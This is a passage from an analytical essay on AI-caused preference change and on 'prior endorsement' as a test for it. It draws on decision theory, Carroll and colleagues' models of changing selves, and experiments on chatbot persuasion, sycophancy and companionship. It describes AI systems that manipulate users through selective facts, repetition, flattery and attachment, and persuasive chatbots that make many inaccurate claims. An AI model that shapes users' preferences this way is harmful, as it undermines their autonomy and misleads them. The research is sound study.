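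The order in which people learn things can also affect which preferences they end up with. In a 2022 version of the article, two voters with identical preferences choose between an honest candidate and a corrupt one with stronger convictions. The first voter watches a debate, comes to care about convictions and favours the corrupt candidate. When she later hears of the corruption, she ignores it because it would spoil her view of her favourite. The second voter hears of the corruption first, comes to care about honesty, and still prefers the honest candidate after the debate. A recommender system that chose what each voter saw first could therefore determine which candidate each preferred, even though both were following their own meta-preferences.

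The greatest difficulty for prior endorsement is that a single lasting change never violates the second condition. Suppose Ruth cares about company in January and quiet in December, and chooses accordingly. An observer using this method would conclude that she prefers caring about quiet to caring about company. The observer would conclude this whether she had agreed to the change, would have agreed, or would have refused, because her choices are the same in all three cases.

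## Changes caused by information and changes caused by other means

Ruth's choices in December don't show whether she approved of the change in her. Choices can also leave open the more basic question of whether a person's preferences have changed or only her beliefs.

### One decision with two explanations

Decision theorists describe a choice under uncertainty with two kinds of number. The probability p(s) is how likely the person thinks an outcome s is, and the utility u(s) is how much she values that outcome. To find the expected utility of an option, one multiplies the two for each possible outcome and adds up the results:

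> expected utility = the sum of p(s) × u(s)

In an invented example, Leila is thinking of leaving her job to open a café, and she discusses it with a chatbot every evening for a month. A thriving café would be worth 10 to her, a bankrupt one −20, and her job is worth 3. At first she thinks the chance of bankruptcy is 0.1, so the café's expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, and she plans to open it. By the end of the month she has decided to keep her job.

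Perhaps the chatbot showed her how often cafés fail, and she now puts the chance of bankruptcy at 0.3. Or perhaps the conversations weakened her wish to work for herself, and a thriving café is now worth only 4 to her. Either change is enough to reverse her decision.

| | Chance of bankruptcy | Worth of a thriving café | Expected utility of the café | Worth of the job | Leila's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
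| Before the conversations | 0.1 | 10 | 7 | 3 | Café |
| Her beliefs have changed | 0.3 | 10 | 1 | 3 | Job |
| Her preferences have changed | 0.1 | 4 | 1.6 | 3 | Job |

In everyday speech, Leila now "prefers" her job in both cases. The standard theory of rational choice, as Dietrich and List (2011) describe it in *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change*, distinguishes two kinds of preference. Fundamental preferences rank fully described outcomes, while preferences about actions also depend on what a person thinks those actions will lead to. New information changes only her preferences about actions. Leila's fundamental preferences are the same after she reads the failure figures, because she still values a thriving café at 10.

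An observer could try to tell the two cases apart by watching Leila make another choice. Suppose a rich aunt guarantees that the café will thrive, and Leila's employer offers her a promotion worth 5. If only her beliefs have changed, she should take the café, which is now certain to be worth 10. If her preferences have changed, the café is worth 4 and she should take the promotion. But this test assumes that Leila trusts her aunt and picks the option with the highest expected utility. She may take the promotion even if her preferences haven't changed, because she doubts the guarantee or is too tired to think the choice through.

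### Why more observation does not help

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. They divide a person into a reward function, which represents her wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all her good sense and biases. They list false beliefs among the things that make people plan badly, so Leila's estimate of the odds belongs with the planner, although their division isn't quite the one between utilities and probabilities.

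Their first theorem is that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour. The proof is short. We can suppose that Leila wants anything at all, even to go bankrupt as soon as possible. Those wants, combined with a planner that ignores them and always produces exactly what she does, fit her behaviour perfectly. The theorem assumes an observer who already knows what she would do in every situation, so watching her for longer wouldn't help.

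Scientists often choose between explanations that fit the data equally well by taking the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't work here, because some of the simplest explanations are absurd. One is that Leila wants nothing and just behaves as she does. Another is that her only wish at each moment is to do whatever she is doing. Any sensible account of her also has a counterpart, about equally simple, in which she wants the exact opposite and reliably pursues the opposite of what she wants. This part of the argument is less secure than the theorem, because how simple an explanation is depends on the language it is written in. Armstrong and Mindermann have to assume a "reasonable" computer language, and nobody has a settled definition of one.

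People can work out what others want, and they often agree about who is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that humans must share assumptions about how wants lead to behaviour, which developers would need to build into an AI system. One such assumption is that people mostly mean what they say. Given that assumption, a developer can ask Leila how likely she thinks bankruptcy is and how much she would enjoy running a thriving café. Her answers may be imperfect, but they can distinguish the two cases, which a developer couldn't tell apart just by knowing whether she resigned.

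### Why information passes the test more easily

The two explanations matter for prior endorsement because Leila would have judged them very differently before the conversations. Suppose the chance of bankruptcy really is 0.3. Then the café is worth 1 and the job 3 by her original values, so the chatbot has saved her from a mistake. She would have made the same decision if she had looked up the figures herself.

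If her preferences have changed instead, the chance of bankruptcy is still 0.1. By her original values, she has given up a café worth 7 for a job worth 3. She might have approved of the change in advance, perhaps because she had always wished she could be content as an employee. But her original values about cafés and jobs don't imply that approval, so someone would have to ask her.

A change caused by information therefore passes the test more easily, because the earlier self's standards support it. But the information has to be true. If the chatbot invented the failure figures, Leila has again given up a café worth 7 for a job worth 3, even though only her beliefs have changed.

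People can also have good reasons for not wanting to know something. A novelist who avoids reviews while she is writing might well act on a bad review if an assistant read it to her, and might still object to having heard it. Her standards for choosing would support the new decision, but her preference-change preferences would not support how she reached it.

### Selective facts and vivid experiences

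An AI system can mislead Leila without telling her anything false. Suppose the chatbot describes 20 real cafés that went bankrupt and leaves out the 180 that did well. If she takes the 20 as typical, she will put the probability of bankruptcy well above 0.1. She would not have accepted this conclusion if she had known how the chatbot chose its examples. Her earlier standards support what she would conclude from a fair selection of the evidence, or from a selection she knew to be biased.

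This condition is hard to apply because every answer leaves something out. A chatbot that listed all two hundred cafés would be fair, but nobody would read the whole list. A developer could instead ask whether the omitted facts would have changed Leila's decision, as they clearly would have in this example.

Vivid experiences are harder to classify. Suppose the chatbot suggests that Leila spend a day helping a café owner close down, and she watches him sell his coffee machine to pay the rent. She might learn how miserable bankruptcy is, in which case her old guess of −20 was too mild. Or she might keep the same opinion of bankruptcy but be unable to stop picturing it. Dietrich and List give the example of a businessman who survives a plane crash and decides to devote his life to charity. He presumably knew before the crash that he could die, so they find it unsatisfactory to explain his decision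 purely by what he learned. Some experiences also teach things that no description can convey, so it is doubtful that anyone can judge them beforehand.

### Changing what a person attends to

A change can also come from a reason the person already knew but had not been counting. In Dietrich and List's model, as in that of Boissonnet and colleagues, only some features of an option count at any one time. Dietrich and List call these features "motivationally salient". Under conditions that the authors set out, the utility of an option x is

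> u(x) = the sum of v(x, j), counting only the salient features j

where v(x, j) is the value the person places on what x offers in respect of feature j.

In one of Dietrich and List's examples, many buyers used to prefer large cars because they were convenient, but small cars became popular as people grew concerned about climate change. Buyers had known all along that large cars used a lot of fuel. Dietrich and List suggest that energy efficiency had become salient, and they presume that some change in preference would remain even after allowing for the price of petrol.

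The same thing could have happened to Leila. Suppose the 10 she gave a thriving café consisted of 6 for being her own boss and 4 for the company of regular customers. If the chatbot talks only about customers, she may stop thinking about independence, which would leave the café worth 4. Its expected utility would then be 1.6, the same as when she really had stopped caring about independence. Dietrich and List extend their model to cover uncertainty, so it can represent both this change and a change in her estimate of the odds.

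If she has only stopped thinking about independence, a reminder may be enough to restore her earlier preference. In *Where do preferences come from?* (2012), Dietrich and List explain how preferences can shift like this while a person's "weighing relation", which ranks combinations of features, stays fixed. Their example is a person choosing between cakes. When only sweetness is salient, she prefers a sweet, unhealthy cake to a healthy one that isn't sweet. When sweetness and health are both salient, she prefers the healthy one. Her weighing relation places health above sweetness throughout.

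The earlier self can use the weighing relation to judge some changes in attention. If an assistant mentions health while she is thinking only about sweetness, it helps her apply a ranking she already has, much as information would. An assistant that steered the conversation away from health would lead her to a choice that conflicts with that ranking, even if everything it told her about sweetness was true.

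However, having more features in mind isn't always an improvement. Dietrich and List mention drivers who care whether a car will impress the neighbours. Someone might know that this thought sways her whenever it comes up, and prefer that it didn't. Her weighing relation doesn't determine whether an assistant should raise the thought, because the relation only ranks features that are already salient. The assistant would need to know which considerations she wants to count, the kind of meta-preference that Boissonnet and colleagues model.

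Many economists would try to describe all of these cases as learning. The car buyer, for example, might have learned that her friends now disapprove of large cars. Dietrich and List reply that describing every case this way requires assuming that people have beliefs about an unnaturally complicated set of possibilities. They also point out that features can stop being salient, whereas learning normally only adds to what a person knows. Their example is a poor person who becomes rich and no longer cares about poverty, although he remembers all the facts about it.

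### Repetition and affection

Suppose the chatbot tells Leila every evening that her colleagues would miss her. On the first evening this may be information, and on the second it may be a useful reminder. By the thirtieth it is neither, and if it still makes her fonder of her job, it does so without giving her a reason. Affection can also make her fonder of her job without giving her a reason, since she may have grown attached to the chatbot and noticed that it sounds happier when she talks about staying.

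Her earlier standards don't support these changes, so they pass the test only if she approved, or would have approved, of the shift itself. She may not know that a shift occurred. If Leila believes she stayed for the salary, she won't think to ask how thirty evenings of repetition affected her. Franklin and colleagues cite Colburn's argument that such hidden influences interfere with autonomy because the person cannot correctly understand why she has the resulting preference. Colburn's account does accept learning and the deliberate shaping of one's own character, in which people direct the change themselves.

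But some changes that have little to do with reasons are clearly for the better. Dietrich and List describe a person with racist preferences who gives them up after bonding with a new neighbour of a different racial background. He probably also learned something about his neighbour, but they doubt that learning explains the whole change. Beforehand, he might well have refused to become less racist. If prior endorsement were necessary, this change would be unacceptable, which is another reason not to require it.

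### Persuasion by information

The largest experiments on AI persuasion suggest that chatbots persuade people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 adults in the UK talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers told the model which side to argue and randomly assigned it one of eight persuasive strategies. Participants rated their agreement with statements of political opinion on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group who had no persuasive conversation.

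A model moved people by 8.34 points when told only to be as persuasive as it could, and by 10.60 points when told to concentrate on facts and evidence, the best result of the eight strategies. Reframing the issue in terms of the listener's moral values did worse than the basic instruction. Tailoring the conversation to the individual added less than half a point on average. Each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, between 36% and 42% of the change remained.

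This seems encouraging for prior endorsement, since information is the kind of influence that passes this test most easily. But the researchers also checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims, using a language model whose ratings they compared with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 78% were accurate under other instructions, but 62% were when the model was told to concentrate on information. With the combination of methods that the researchers estimated to be most persuasive, the AI moved people by 15.9 points and made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, nearly 30% of them inaccurate.

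The models' persuasiveness does not seem to have come from their false claims. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, its accuracy fell further but it did not become significantly more persuasive. Across the experiments, the researchers also detected no advantage for inaccurate claims over accurate ones after controlling for the total number of claims. The false claims may be a side effect of producing so many claims so quickly. A participant who changed her mind because of a false claim was still misled, and even a perfectly accurate model in these experiments would have been arguing for one side.

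Hackenburg and colleagues measured attitudes, which can change when either beliefs or preferences change. Someone who comes to agree more strongly that the government should build more houses may have new beliefs about rents, or may care more about young people than before. The importance of information suggests that much of the change was in beliefs, but the ratings cannot separate the two. The newest models in these experiments date from early 2025. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) has since reported the result in its title.

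### Flattery and apologies

Flattery can change what people intend to do while giving them very little information. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with and flatter their users too much. They first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged every one of these writers to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average.

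The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers secretly instructed the chatbot to treat the participant's behaviour as either reasonable and justified or unreasonable and unjustified. Afterwards, those who had talked to the flattering chatbot rated themselves about 25% more in the right than the others did (1.04 points on a seven-point scale) and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship (0.49 points). The effects were larger in the two experiments where participants imagined themselves in someone else's conflict and read a single reply. In one of these, telling participants that the reply came from a human rather than an AI made no significant difference to either effect.

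Participants also rated the flattering replies as better, and they were 13% more likely to say they would come back for similar advice. A developer who trained a model on those ratings would be rewarding flattery.

The experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition, so they can't show how much the flattering chatbot reduced people's willingness to apologise and how much the critical one increased it. Cheng and colleagues explain that participants often took replies meant to be neutral as approval.

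The experiments measured a belief and an intention, neither of which is a basic preference. The belief was about how far a person was in the right, which is a moral judgment about a past event. According to the article's 2025 preprint, the three questions about repair asked participants whether they should apologise, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves. A woman who values her sister as much as ever could answer no to all three because she now believes that she did nothing wrong. If so, her preferences are unchanged and the chatbot has given her a poorly supported belief.

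Attention may also have played a part. In an exploratory analysis, Cheng and colleagues found that the flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. On Dietrich and List's account, the sister's feelings could have stopped being salient to the woman without her caring about them any less. She would probably object to this if someone pointed it out beforehand, since people often ask for advice to hear what they have overlooked.

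### Liking a companion less and wanting it more

Neither set of experiments tracked what people wanted from week to week. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) did in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to versions of a chatbot that ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. They made these versions by adjusting the model's internal calculations by measured amounts, which gave them finer control than written instructions would have. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions a month later.

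The researchers distinguished liking, the pleasure people take in an experience, from wanting, the urge to seek it out or continue it. The two usually occur together, but in addiction one can occur without the other. After the first conversation, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, out of 100, than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth conversation, the difference had shrunk to 4 points. Over the same weeks, participants became sadder about their conversations ending, and this sadness increased faster with the relationship-seeking versions. At the end of the month, people who had used those versions also had a stronger intention, by about 6 points, to seek AI companionship in future. A single conversation had no detectable effect on this intention.

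Liking and wanting still moved together for most participants, but 23% came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. The researchers estimate that one additional person showed this pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one. They found no discernible benefit to participants' emotional or social health from the relationship-seeking versions.

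Of the three groups of experiments, this one comes closest to measuring preferences, but it measures wanting indirectly, mainly through weekly reports of sadness. Most of the increase in reported sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access, and being sorry that something is over isn't quite the same as wanting more of it. Participants' stated intention to seek AI companionship is better evidence of a preference shift, although it doesn't show whether they acted on it.

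Beliefs changed too. After four weeks, people who had used the relationship-seeking versions were about 5 points more inclined to believe that AI really is conscious, although most participants still thought it was not. This could explain some of the attachment, since anyone who suspects a chatbot has feelings has a reason to be sorry to leave it. But it would be a poor reason here, because the friendliness came from a setting the researchers had chosen.

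When liking and wanting diverge, the prior endorsement test needs a more specific question. A participant asked on the first day whether she would like to grow closer to a warm and engaging chatbot might happily say yes. She might answer differently if the developer told her that people tend to enjoy these conversations less over the weeks, and that some of them still want the chatbot more.

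## When the earlier self and the later self disagree

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit describes a young Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates in a few years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should regard the man who asks as his "corrupted later self".

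Suppose that in middle age he does ask. Parfit thinks the man's wife may feel she has obligations to two different people, and that the older man can't release her from a promise she made to the younger one. The two men may both be right about the facts, such as how poor the peasants are and what the land is worth, and still want different things.

The young man did not approve of losing his ideals, so an AI assistant that wore them down by reminding him every week how comfortable landowners are would fail the prior endorsement test. But his wife did nothing to change him, and she wants to know whose instructions to follow now. Alice's assistant had the same problem when she first asked it for fast food. The prior endorsement test is for judging whether it is acceptable to cause a preference shift, and it doesn't settle what anyone owes the later self afterward.

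### Better off, as judged by themselves

Policymakers face a similar disagreement when they use nudges, which steer people's choices without forbidding any option. For example, a nudge might enroll employees in a pension unless they opt out. A nudge is usually considered good if it makes people better off "as judged by themselves". *Freedom, Transformative Experiences, Law, and Testimony* (Sunstein and Paul, 2024) traces this standard to the liberal political tradition because it gives authority to people's own judgments.

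The standard works well when people's judgments stay the same. Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, distinguishes three kinds of case. In the first, people already know what they want and the nudge helps them get it, as a clear sign helps a traveller find the station. In the second, the nudge helps people overcome a self-control problem. In the third, people would be content with the results of several different nudges, or the nudge itself shapes the preferences by which they later judge it.

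Collins (2018), in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, quotes an example from Sunstein. Mary's employer automatically enrols her in a cheap health plan with limited cover, and she prefers it. If she had started out in an expensive plan with generous cover, she would have preferred that one. Either way, she would think her plan was good for her, so asking her afterwards can't show which plan her employer should have chosen.

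Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, argue that the "as judged by themselves" standard is indeterminate for life-changing choices, because people might be happy whichever way they choose. They think some measure of welfare might still settle the matter, although there are serious doubts about whether such different lives can be compared. Prior endorsement avoids this indeterminacy by making the earlier self the judge, provided she has a view. But that choice needs defending, since the later self has to live with the result.

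### Bob and the conspiracy videos

Carroll and colleagues, who devised the example of Alice, built a formal model of the disagreement. AI researchers usually describe a decision problem with a set of possible states of the world, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a single reward function. This model has a separate reward function for each frame of mind the person could be in, and an action can change that frame of mind as well as the world.

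In the model, Rθ is the reward function of a person in frame of mind θ. It can score any action, including one that happens while the person is in another frame of mind. For example, a sober person can have firm views about whether her friends should let her drive when she is drunk. A frame of mind includes beliefs and emotions, so the reward function can change without a shift in preferences.

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy content, which makes him a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, in which case he returns to his natural frame of mind. Natural Bob's reward function scores each showing at −100, even after he has become a conspiracy theorist. The conspiracy theorist's reward function scores each showing at +100. In another example, which they describe as mathematically identical, doing nothing scores +10 a step under the person's first reward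 function and −100 under the other. With those values, ten steps give these totals.

| Policy | By natural Bob's reward function | By the conspiracy theorist's | By whichever Bob holds at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always show conspiracy content | −1,000 | +1,000 | +800 |
| Do nothing | +100 | −1,000 | +100 |

The +800 comes from one showing, which natural Bob hates, and nine more, which the conspiracy theorist enjoys. No policy is best for both versions of Bob. Carroll and colleagues call situations like this "normatively ambiguous".

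Most people would side with natural Bob, but the reason can't be found in the numbers in the reward functions. Another example has the same numbers. Diana is lying tired on the couch, scrolling through bad news on her phone, and her AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. Tired Diana hates the nudges. Once energetic, she wants them, even on days when she is tired. Many people would side with energetic Diana, although her reward function matches the conspiracy theorist's. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the right answer, if there is one, may depend on facts that the reward functions leave out.

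### Four ways to score a changing person

A developer has to tell the AI system which reward function counts. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, and four are most relevant to prior endorsement.

The real-time objective scores each step by the reward function the person has at that step, on the grounds that whoever lives through a moment should judge it. Recommender systems trained for long-term engagement do roughly this, because each click records what the user wants at the time. For Bob, this objective favours conspiracy content by 800 to 100. Converting him overtakes doing nothing by the third step, when the totals are 100 and 30.

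Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for people who have two possible reward functions and can't return to the first. If the best average score is higher after the change than without it, the real-time objective will always favour the change over a long enough period. The invented football fan in the first section illustrates the same pattern.

The real-time objective can even favour a change that both selves oppose. In another of the researchers' examples, a person's first reward function gives 5 to being left alone and 0 to being influenced. After the influence, she scores everything 20 points higher, so being left alone is worth 25 and being influenced is worth 20. In either frame of mind, she would rather be left alone. Yet over ten steps, influencing her until the last step scores 185 points, against 50 for leaving her alone. An AI system could do this by putting people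 in a generous mood that wore off whenever the system stopped influencing them.

The final objective scores every step by the reward function the person ends up with. This has some appeal because people often understand an experience better in retrospect. But it gives the AI system even more reason to convert Bob, since his later self's scores entirely replace his earlier self's objections. Converting him is now worthwhile even over a single step. Carroll and colleagues compare this objective to training chatbots from human feedback, since an answer may already have swayed the annotators by the time they rate it.

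The initial objective scores every step by the reward function the person starts with, so the AI system leaves natural Bob alone. A developer does something similar when they first learn what a user wants and then train a system to deliver it over many conversations.

The remaining objective requires unambiguous desirability, which means that every reward function the person could come to have ranks the policy at least as high as doing nothing. Among the policies that qualify, the best is one that no other improves on for one self without being worse for another. Bob's AI system must do nothing, because natural Bob objects to even one showing.

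The condition sometimes allows an AI system to influence a person's choice. Carroll and colleagues describe someone who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and whose undecided self, cook self and teacher self all agree that staying stuck is the worst outcome. The system may then encourage either career. But in most of their examples it must do nothing. Diana's trainer, for example, could not try to get her off the couch. They present this caution as the condition's main weakness.

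### Prior endorsement as a condition on policies

Carroll and colleagues do not include prior endorsement among their objectives, but one can write it in their terms. Let V(π, θ) be the total score that the reward function Rθ is expected to give a policy π over the whole period. If θ₀ is the person's frame of mind at the start, the condition is

> V(π, θ₀) ≥ V(doing nothing, θ₀)

Prior endorsement is a weaker test than unambiguous desirability, which requires every possible self to rank a policy at least as high as doing nothing. Prior endorsement requires this only of the earlier self, so a policy can pass even if it appals the later one.

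The initial objective requires the AI system to maximise the earlier self's score, whereas prior endorsement only determines what the system may do. Suppose that in January Ruth would give 100 points to a year without her assistant, 120 to a year in which it taught her to enjoy an occasional quiet evening, and 150 to a year in which it filled her diary with friends. The initial objective requires the assistant to fill her diary. Prior endorsement allows all three years, so the assistant can consider other things, including what Ruth asks for in June.

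The condition also depends on what the reward function includes. If Ruth's January reward function measures only how much she enjoys each kind of evening that month, it gives a year of solitude a very low score, even in the version of her story where she would have welcomed the change. It has to include her preferences about her own future preferences, or the condition will forbid changes that she approves of. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model expresses such preferences only indirectly, and they suggest letting reward functions score the move from one reward function to another.

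Doing nothing is hard to define. For Ruth's assistant, it might mean that she has no assistant, or that she has one that speaks only when she speaks to it. Researchers who study whether social media platforms amplify certain content face the same choice. Some compare a platform's feed with one that shows the newest posts first, others with random recommendations, and others with life without the platform. If Ruth would have seen her friends four evenings a week without an assistant, but only two with a typical one, then an assistant that leaves her with three passes when compared with a typical assistant but may fail when compared with none.

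The baseline can also include changes that nobody would want. If Bob's brother-in-law is about to make him a conspiracy theorist anyway, an AI system that makes him one a little more slowly might leave natural Bob better off than if it did nothing. The condition would then permit the system to do this, although natural Bob would surely rather it did something else.

### Derek becomes a poet

The conspiracy videos fail both prior endorsement and unambiguous desirability. Another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, adapted from Parfit, meets only one of these conditions. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it doesn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If it does, he will dislike the life and score each further step as a poet at −10.

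The assistant's encouragement passes the prior endorsement test because Derek's first reward function ranks the poet's life above the one he would otherwise lead. The initial objective requires the assistant to keep encouraging him for as long as it runs, however miserable he becomes. Unambiguous desirability rules the encouragement out because Derek, as an unhappy poet, would prefer that the assistant had done nothing. The final objective has the strangest result. It requires the assistant to encourage him until the last step and then stop, presumably because Derek then regains his ambition and looks back with approval on his years of poetry.

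If prior endorsement were sufficient, the assistant would be justified in making Derek miserable. One could reply that he accepted unhappiness in advance, and that people are entitled to choose hard lives for something they care about. That is a fairly convincing defence of the assistant's first encouragement, but it is much less convincing in the third year, when Derek says every morning that he wants to stop and the assistant talks him out of it.

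Derek's early approval could justify helping him become a poet without justifying efforts to keep him one. In Enoch's terms, the unhappy Derek also has a claim to sovereignty, because he is awake and can say what he wants. The assistant should therefore seek his approval again before trying to influence him further, and take his new preferences into account. This is difficult because the assistant helped create those preferences.

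### Lock-in

Lock-in is the opposite danger, in which a system keeps serving a person's earlier preferences and so stops those preferences from changing. The term comes from discussions of the risk that advanced AI might permanently fix the values of whole societies. Carroll and colleagues apply it to a single person whom an AI system keeps unnaturally attached to one reward function.

Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer learns what he wants. Under the initial objective, the AI system's best policy is to show him conspiracy content at every step. If he returns to his natural frame of mind and wants the videos to stop, the best policy is still to ignore him and convert him back. Asking him again from time to time may not help, because a locked-in Bob will say that he wants more videos.

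Prior endorsement allows converting Bob back but doesn't require it, since doing nothing always passes. An endless supply of videos scores 1,000 by the conspiracy theorist's reward function and doing nothing scores −1,000, so converting Bob back passes easily. This is another reason not to treat the earlier self's approval as sufficient, and it shows how much the test's result depends on when the developer measures Bob's preferences.

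Requiring the earlier self's approval causes a different kind of lock-in because it can block help. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot whose user, Charlie, endorses his own unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot trained on his initial preferences may encourage those patterns, even if he would have come to question them without it. A chatbot that needed his prior endorsement could leave him alone instead, but it couldn't challenge him if he would rather have no therapy than be challenged. If approval were necessary, people would get no help with the preferences they were most wrong to be satisfied with.

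In some cases, asking an earlier version of the person solves this problem. Charlie presumably had some reason for opening a therapy app, and Diana may have hired her trainer on a Sunday afternoon when she felt energetic. If so, the relevant approval came before the tired evening on the couch, and the nudges pass the test. But searching a person's past for whichever self agrees with the developer would make the test too easy to pass. The test also can't help if Charlie has been content with his habits for as long as he can remember.

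Carroll and colleagues examine an objective designed to allow some preference change. It scores each step by the preferences the person would have had at that point if the AI system had done nothing. Charlie's chatbot could then act on the doubts he would have had anyway. But it could not help him improve faster or further than he would have alone, unless he would have come to want that help without its influence. Under this objective, Derek's assistant still turns him into an unhappy poet, because without it he would have kept wanting to be a poet.

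### Giving both selves a weight

One could give weight to both selves' values rather than let one self decide. Pettigrew defends this approach in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). He holds that a person facing a choice should take a weighted average of how much her past, present and future selves value each option, and choose the option with the highest average.

Suppose a preference shift would lead to a life worth 2 to the earlier self and 9 to the later self. Without the shift, the person stays as she is, and her life is worth 6 to her throughout. If w is the weight on the earlier self and 1 − w the weight on the later one, then changing is better when

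> 2w + 9(1 − w) > 6

which is true only if w is below 3/7, or about 0.43. With equal weights, the changed life averages 5.5 and she should stay as she is. If she gives her earlier self a weight of only one quarter, it averages 7.25 and she should change.

The arithmetic is the same as in Bernheim and colleagues' model of chosen worldviews, but they were describing how people might choose their preferences, while Pettigrew is arguing about how people ought to choose.

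The averages also show that prior endorsement is ambiguous. If the earlier self considers only what she values now, she compares 2 with 6 and refuses. If she also cares about what her later self will value, and gives that self three quarters of the weight, she compares 7.25 with 6 and agrees. Both answers come from the earlier self, but the second is closer to what people ordinarily mean by approving of a change, since someone who agrees to have children doesn't usually ignore everything she will care about as a parent. So the test can include weights, as long as the person sets them herself. A developer who set w to one quarter for her would be overruling her, even though the test would still appear to rely on her judgment.

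In later work on nudges, Pettigrew proposed that people should judge a nudge beneficial to them both before and after it. He meant their overall judgments, which already give some weight to other selves. Carroll and colleagues regard unambiguous desirability as generalising this proposal to policies that influence people over many steps. Under this requirement, Ruth's later approval can't make up for her earlier refusal, nor can Derek's earlier approval make up for his later misery.

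One difficulty with weighting is that, like Bernheim and colleagues' model, it needs a common scale for both selves. If the shift only makes the person score more generously, so that her 9 is really worth 4.5, no choice of weights favours it. Carroll and colleagues add that someone who reconsiders her weights at every decision may make a plan and then abandon it, even if each set of weights was reasonable. They also doubt that people can separate the weights from what they value. For example, Natural Bob's −100 may already include everything he thinks about the happiness of a future Bob who believes in conspiracies.

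### Judging from the end

Kanwal and Tran come closer to siding with the later self. They argue that AI developers should guide how people's preferences develop instead of serving the preferences people have at one moment. They want the resulting path to be "reflectively endorsed", meaning that the person's final preferences support it.

Their reasons come from research on how preferences form. They describe preferences as having layers, from passing urges through practical goals to a sense of identity and abstract values, all of which change over a lifetime. Teenagers are especially sensitive to novelty and their friends' approval, while older adults tend to care more about close relationships. Schools, tools and other people influence these changes, often without anyone regretting it. On this view, a seventeen-year-old's preferences are no more authentic than the ones she will have at forty,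 and giving the seventeen-year-old a permanent veto would favour one stage of her development only because it came first.

This is a good objection to treating the earlier self as the true self. It is weaker against the argument that the earlier self's approval matters because it predates the AI system's influence. Ruth's parents, school and friends helped to make her sociable, but her assistant did not, and the test is meant to judge the assistant's conduct.

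Elizabeth Harman gives a reason for distrusting later approval even when nobody has been manipulated. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning and the Significance of Future Desires* (2009), she considers parents deciding whether their deaf baby should have a treatment that would allow it to hear. They may correctly predict that if they decline, the child will grow up glad to be deaf, and they will be glad they declined. Harman argues that this prediction does not justify declining. People reasonably become attached to the lives they have, so they can reasonably be glad of a choice even if another would have been better. Similarly, a girl who has a baby at fourteen will probably love the child and be glad she had it, but that isn't a good reason to have a baby at that age.

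The same could be true of Ruth. By December she has a routine, a shelf of favourite novels and a settled idea of herself as someone who likes quiet. She would be sorry to lose these things, and may sincerely approve of how she got them. Kanwal and Tran's limits on manipulation, and their requirement that preferences have a sound basis in fact, would catch an assistant that had lied to her, but they would not necessarily correct for attachment, which can develop without lies.

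Attachment can bias the earlier self as well. In January, Ruth is used to her friends and her four evenings out, and she may refuse a better life because it isn't hers yet. So Harman's argument shows that the later self's gladness is weak evidence about whether the assistant should have caused the change, but not that the earlier self judges better. That gladness may still be an excellent reason not to reverse the change now. If Ruth is content in December, someone who forced her back into company would be doing to her much what the assistant did.

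### A simulation of anchoring

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, simulated what happens when AI assistants hold people to their past values. Each of the 1,000 simulated people had a personal assistant and values represented by a point in a 60-dimensional space. A second point, which drifted over time, represented the values best suited to current social conditions. People moved towards that point as they learned from experience, and also towards the average of their neighbours' values. Each assistant kept a running average of its user's past values and pulled the user back towards it.

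The stronger the assistants' pull, the further people fell behind the changing conditions and the lower their final utility was. After a sudden change in conditions, people with strongly anchoring assistants took longer to recover. When the researchers made this change extreme, a weakly anchored population recovered quickly, but a strongly anchored one stayed badly adapted. Its members kept using their assistants heavily because each assistant still agreed with its user, even though both were out of date.

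For one person and one assistant, with conditions changing at a constant speed, the researchers derived how far behind the person ends up:

> distance behind = speed of change × (a + m) ÷ (m × e)

Here a is the strength of the assistant's pull, m is how quickly the assistant updates its picture of the user, and e is how quickly the user learns from experience. With the simulation's default values of 0.1 for m and 0.05 for e, a person with no pull from an assistant stays 20 steps' worth of change behind. A pull of 0.1 doubles this to 40, and a pull of 0.5 raises it to 120. If an assistant with a pull of 0.5 updates five times as quickly, the figure falls back to 40. An assistant that holds people to their past values therefore does less damage if it updates its picture of them quickly.

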